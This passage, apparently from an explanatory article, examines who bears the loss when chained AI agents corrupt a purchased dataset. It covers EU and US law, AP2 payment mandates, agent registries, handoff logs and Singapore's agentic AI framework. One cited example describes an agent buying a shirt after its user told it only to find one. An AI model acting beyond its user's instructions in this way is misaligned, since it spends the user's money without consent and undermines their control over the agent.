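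If C's company had a cap like this, B's company would recover $12 and bear the remaining $888. If B's company had also capped its liability at the price, A's firm would recover $40 and bear $860, and B's company would bear $28. C's company, whose agent corrupted the rows, would bear the least, at $12.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

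The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely.

None of this would help A's firm, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but not a business's purely financial loss. The dataset probably isn't a product either, because the directive's preamble excludes the content of digital files. If a defective agent destroyed a hobbyist's family photographs, the hobbyist would have a much better claim.

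### What happens when nobody recorded the handoffs

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in June 2026, argues that liability law still assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it. In a chain of agents, nobody may have chosen the particular combination that did the work. Srinivasan finds that this causes trouble for several established doctrines:

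- **Component parts.** Product liability law expects a manufacturer to choose the parts of its product in advance. B chose C while the job was under way, so it is unclear whether B's developer "assembled" anything.
- **Answering for someone else's acts.** An employer is liable for what its employees do in their jobs. A court applying this idea to agents would look for whoever authorised C's work, but no person at B's company had heard of C.
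- **Joint fault.** The court has to know what each party contributed, and most systems don't record what agents pass to one another.

A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses this defence when several companies' systems interact. The more natural reading is that they all do. But each can still argue that another company's agent was at fault, and the law doesn't set out how a court should divide the loss among them.

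Missing records could easily defeat the firm's claim against C's company. If nobody kept a copy of the file that B sent to C, the court can't tell whether C corrupted clean rows or returned rows that were already bad. If B's company had kept copies from before and after the cleaning, comparing them might take a few minutes.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that anyone could trace to its developer. Lawmakers would then choose a rule for dividing losses, such as joint liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

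Under the last of these, B's developer would be presumed responsible unless it could show otherwise. Victims would need less evidence, but this could be hard on a developer whose customer had switched off B's checks to save money.

Srinivasan's argument applies less to the firm's contract claim. If B's company promised clean rows, A's firm only has to show that the rows it received were corrupt and what they cost it. The records between B and C matter if the contract excludes the claim, B's company has disappeared, or B's company wants its money back from C's company.

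### What an AP2 mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, standardises mandates, the signed records of what a principal has authorised. Version 0.2 of the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, uses two linked pairs of records. A Checkout Mandate and its receipt cover what the agent is buying, and a Payment Mandate and its receipt cover the payment.

For the dataset, they might work as follows:

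1. A's firm approves limits in advance, such as one customer dataset for no more than $50.
2. The Checkout Mandate records the purchase that A is making under those limits, which is B's dataset for $40.
3. The Payment Mandate authorises a $40 payment for that purchase and no other.
4. The receipts record the outcome of the checkout and the payment.

The digital signatures would reveal any later change. If A's firm claimed that its limit had been $30, B's company could produce the mandate.

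Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes the kind of dispute that signed mandates could prevent. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. These records may all be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. If the retailer could check a signed mandate that prohibited buying, it could refuse the order.

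But AP2 doesn't decide who bears a loss, as Luitel points out, or how long companies must keep the evidence. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, adds that a signature can't prove that the agent understood what its user wanted. An agent with a $5,000 budget might book a family's flights for the wrong weekend even though every payment was properly authorised.

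Wagman would decide in advance who bears such losses, perhaps by placing them on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. In the $40 deal, C could have compared the file before and after cleaning it, and B could have looked at a sample before sending it on. The rule would place the loss on the company with the cheaper effective check, so a court or card network would still need to know something about how both agents worked.

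At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney proposed that AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule would help with the unwanted shirt but wouldn't settle the $900 claim, because A bought what its firm wanted and B may have done what its company told it to do.

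### Registries and logs

An agent registry links each agent to the person or organisation behind it, as Hadfield's registration rule would, but an entry is only as reliable as the checks used to verify it. One operator may be able to create many identities easily, and an agent can advertise abilities it doesn't have. Storing the entries on a blockchain doesn't solve this. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can show that a claim existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was true. If C's entry falsely called it a reliable cleaner, the blockchain would preserve that false claim.

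Logs of what the agents did are most useful when a reader can match one company's entries with another's. Luitel suggests giving each job a reference that travels with every request and appears in every company's records. B would pass the reference for A's order on to C, so an investigator could connect the $40 purchase with the $12 one. The reference would not authorize anything by itself, and it should expire quickly because it could also help companies track their customers.

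Each agent's log can look fine even when the final result is wrong. Suppose C writes dates with the day first and B reads them with the month first, so that 3 April becomes 4 March. C's log shows a successful cleaning job and B's a successful import, and the error appears only when someone reads the two together. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Jan and colleagues on this problem, where even good logs of individual agents might not explain a harm that came from their interaction.

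Some of the technical work is under way. Srinivasan notes that OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software logs, has published conventions for recording what agents do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft paper on agent identity and permission in February 2026. Luitel reports that its proposed first effort covers agents working inside organisations but not those arriving from untrusted outside sources. It would therefore not cover dealings between B and C, which are outsiders to each other.

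### Four things to prove about the dataset

"Proof" that a deal went through can mean four different things: that the agent did the task, that the result meets the agreed terms, that the payment settled, or that a particular party is liable. Zhu and colleagues similarly list task proof, payment, audit and liability separately, and they treat legal liability as something a blockchain cannot determine.

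The records of the $40 deal would supply these proofs unevenly:

| Record | Was the task done? | Does the result meet the terms? | Did the payment settle? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates for A's purchase | No | No, but they may show what A ordered | No, they only authorise it | Helps show that A's firm agreed to buy |
| Payment receipt or blockchain transfer | No | No | Yes | No |
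| B's delivery log | Shows that B sent a file | No | No | Helps show whether B checked the file |
| Copies of the file before and after cleaning | Show what C changed | Yes, if someone tests them against the terms | No | Help show where the fault arose |
| Registry entries | No | No | No | Name the companies behind B and C |
| Terms of sale | No | Set the standard | No | Show what B's company promised and excluded |

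Payment is the easiest to prove, but the blockchain would confirm an x402 transfer in the same way if B had sent an empty file.

Proof that B did the task is only slightly more informative, since B did send a file with the right name and perhaps the right number of rows.

To show that the result falls short, someone has to open the file and compare it with what B promised. A could do this, or the companies could name an outside tester in advance.

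The records don't determine who is liable. A court, an arbitrator or the companies themselves would have to apply a rule to the evidence, and A's firm could be left with $810 or $270 depending on the rule.

### The proposed AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (AI AGENT Act, S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It would require large online platforms to let people use outside agents to shop, post and manage their accounts. The draft Warner released in June defined a large platform as one with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026).

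The bill would place duties on the agents and, in effect, on their providers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, an agent would have to follow its user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, protect the user's data, and keep auditable records in real time. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity, authority and actions.

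These duties would protect the agent's own user and wouldn't make B owe anything to A. The bill would probably not cover this deal, because it concerns consumers using large platforms. Even if A's owner were a consumer buying on such a platform, the record-keeping requirement would apply to A but not necessarily to sellers like B or suppliers like C. Luitel also notes that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems.

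Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The bill would therefore improve some of the evidence but would not supply a rule for dividing the $900. In July it was before the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

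### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is guidance for organisations, not a statute. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and was updated in June.

Under this framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Organisations should record when someone passes authority to an agent, and in what capacity the agent acts. They should also agree with outside suppliers on who is responsible for what, and ask for features such as logs of the tools an agent has used. If B's company had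 followed this advice when it set B up, it would have a much better chance of showing what C did.

The drug company MSD, one of the framework's case studies, is more cautious. By default, it keeps agents from outside vendors within those vendors' own platforms, because actions across platforms may not have been thoroughly tested. If B's company had used the same rule, B might never have been able to hire C. The rule avoids the problem of tracing responsibility between companies, but it gives up much of what makes a machine-to-machine economy useful.

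IMDA's separate paper on liability doesn't propose a new law. Rajah & Tann report that the paper's working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community generally thought existing law could adapt, though with serious practical difficulties. The group left several questions for further study, including who should bear the loss when an agent does something nobody could have foreseen.

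Singapore's government has since concentrated on testing and identity. In October it released a starter kit for testing agents (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). A company that used the kit might have some evidence of reasonable care if someone later sued it for negligence.

On 4 November, the Singaporean member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and mandate. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the minister Jasmin Lau supported the aim but didn't commit to building a registry. The government will first work with industry and then assess whether one is needed. IMDA and several internet companies are exploring whether the system that translates website names into addresses could also identify agents. The country's financial regulator is developing a way to check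 an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and the government's technology agency is building an internal registry of public-sector agents and the officers responsible for them.

Lau told Parliament, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Two days later, three Singapore agencies warned people who use personal agents such as Dots that they may be liable for the agents' actions, depending on the circumstances and the law, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026).
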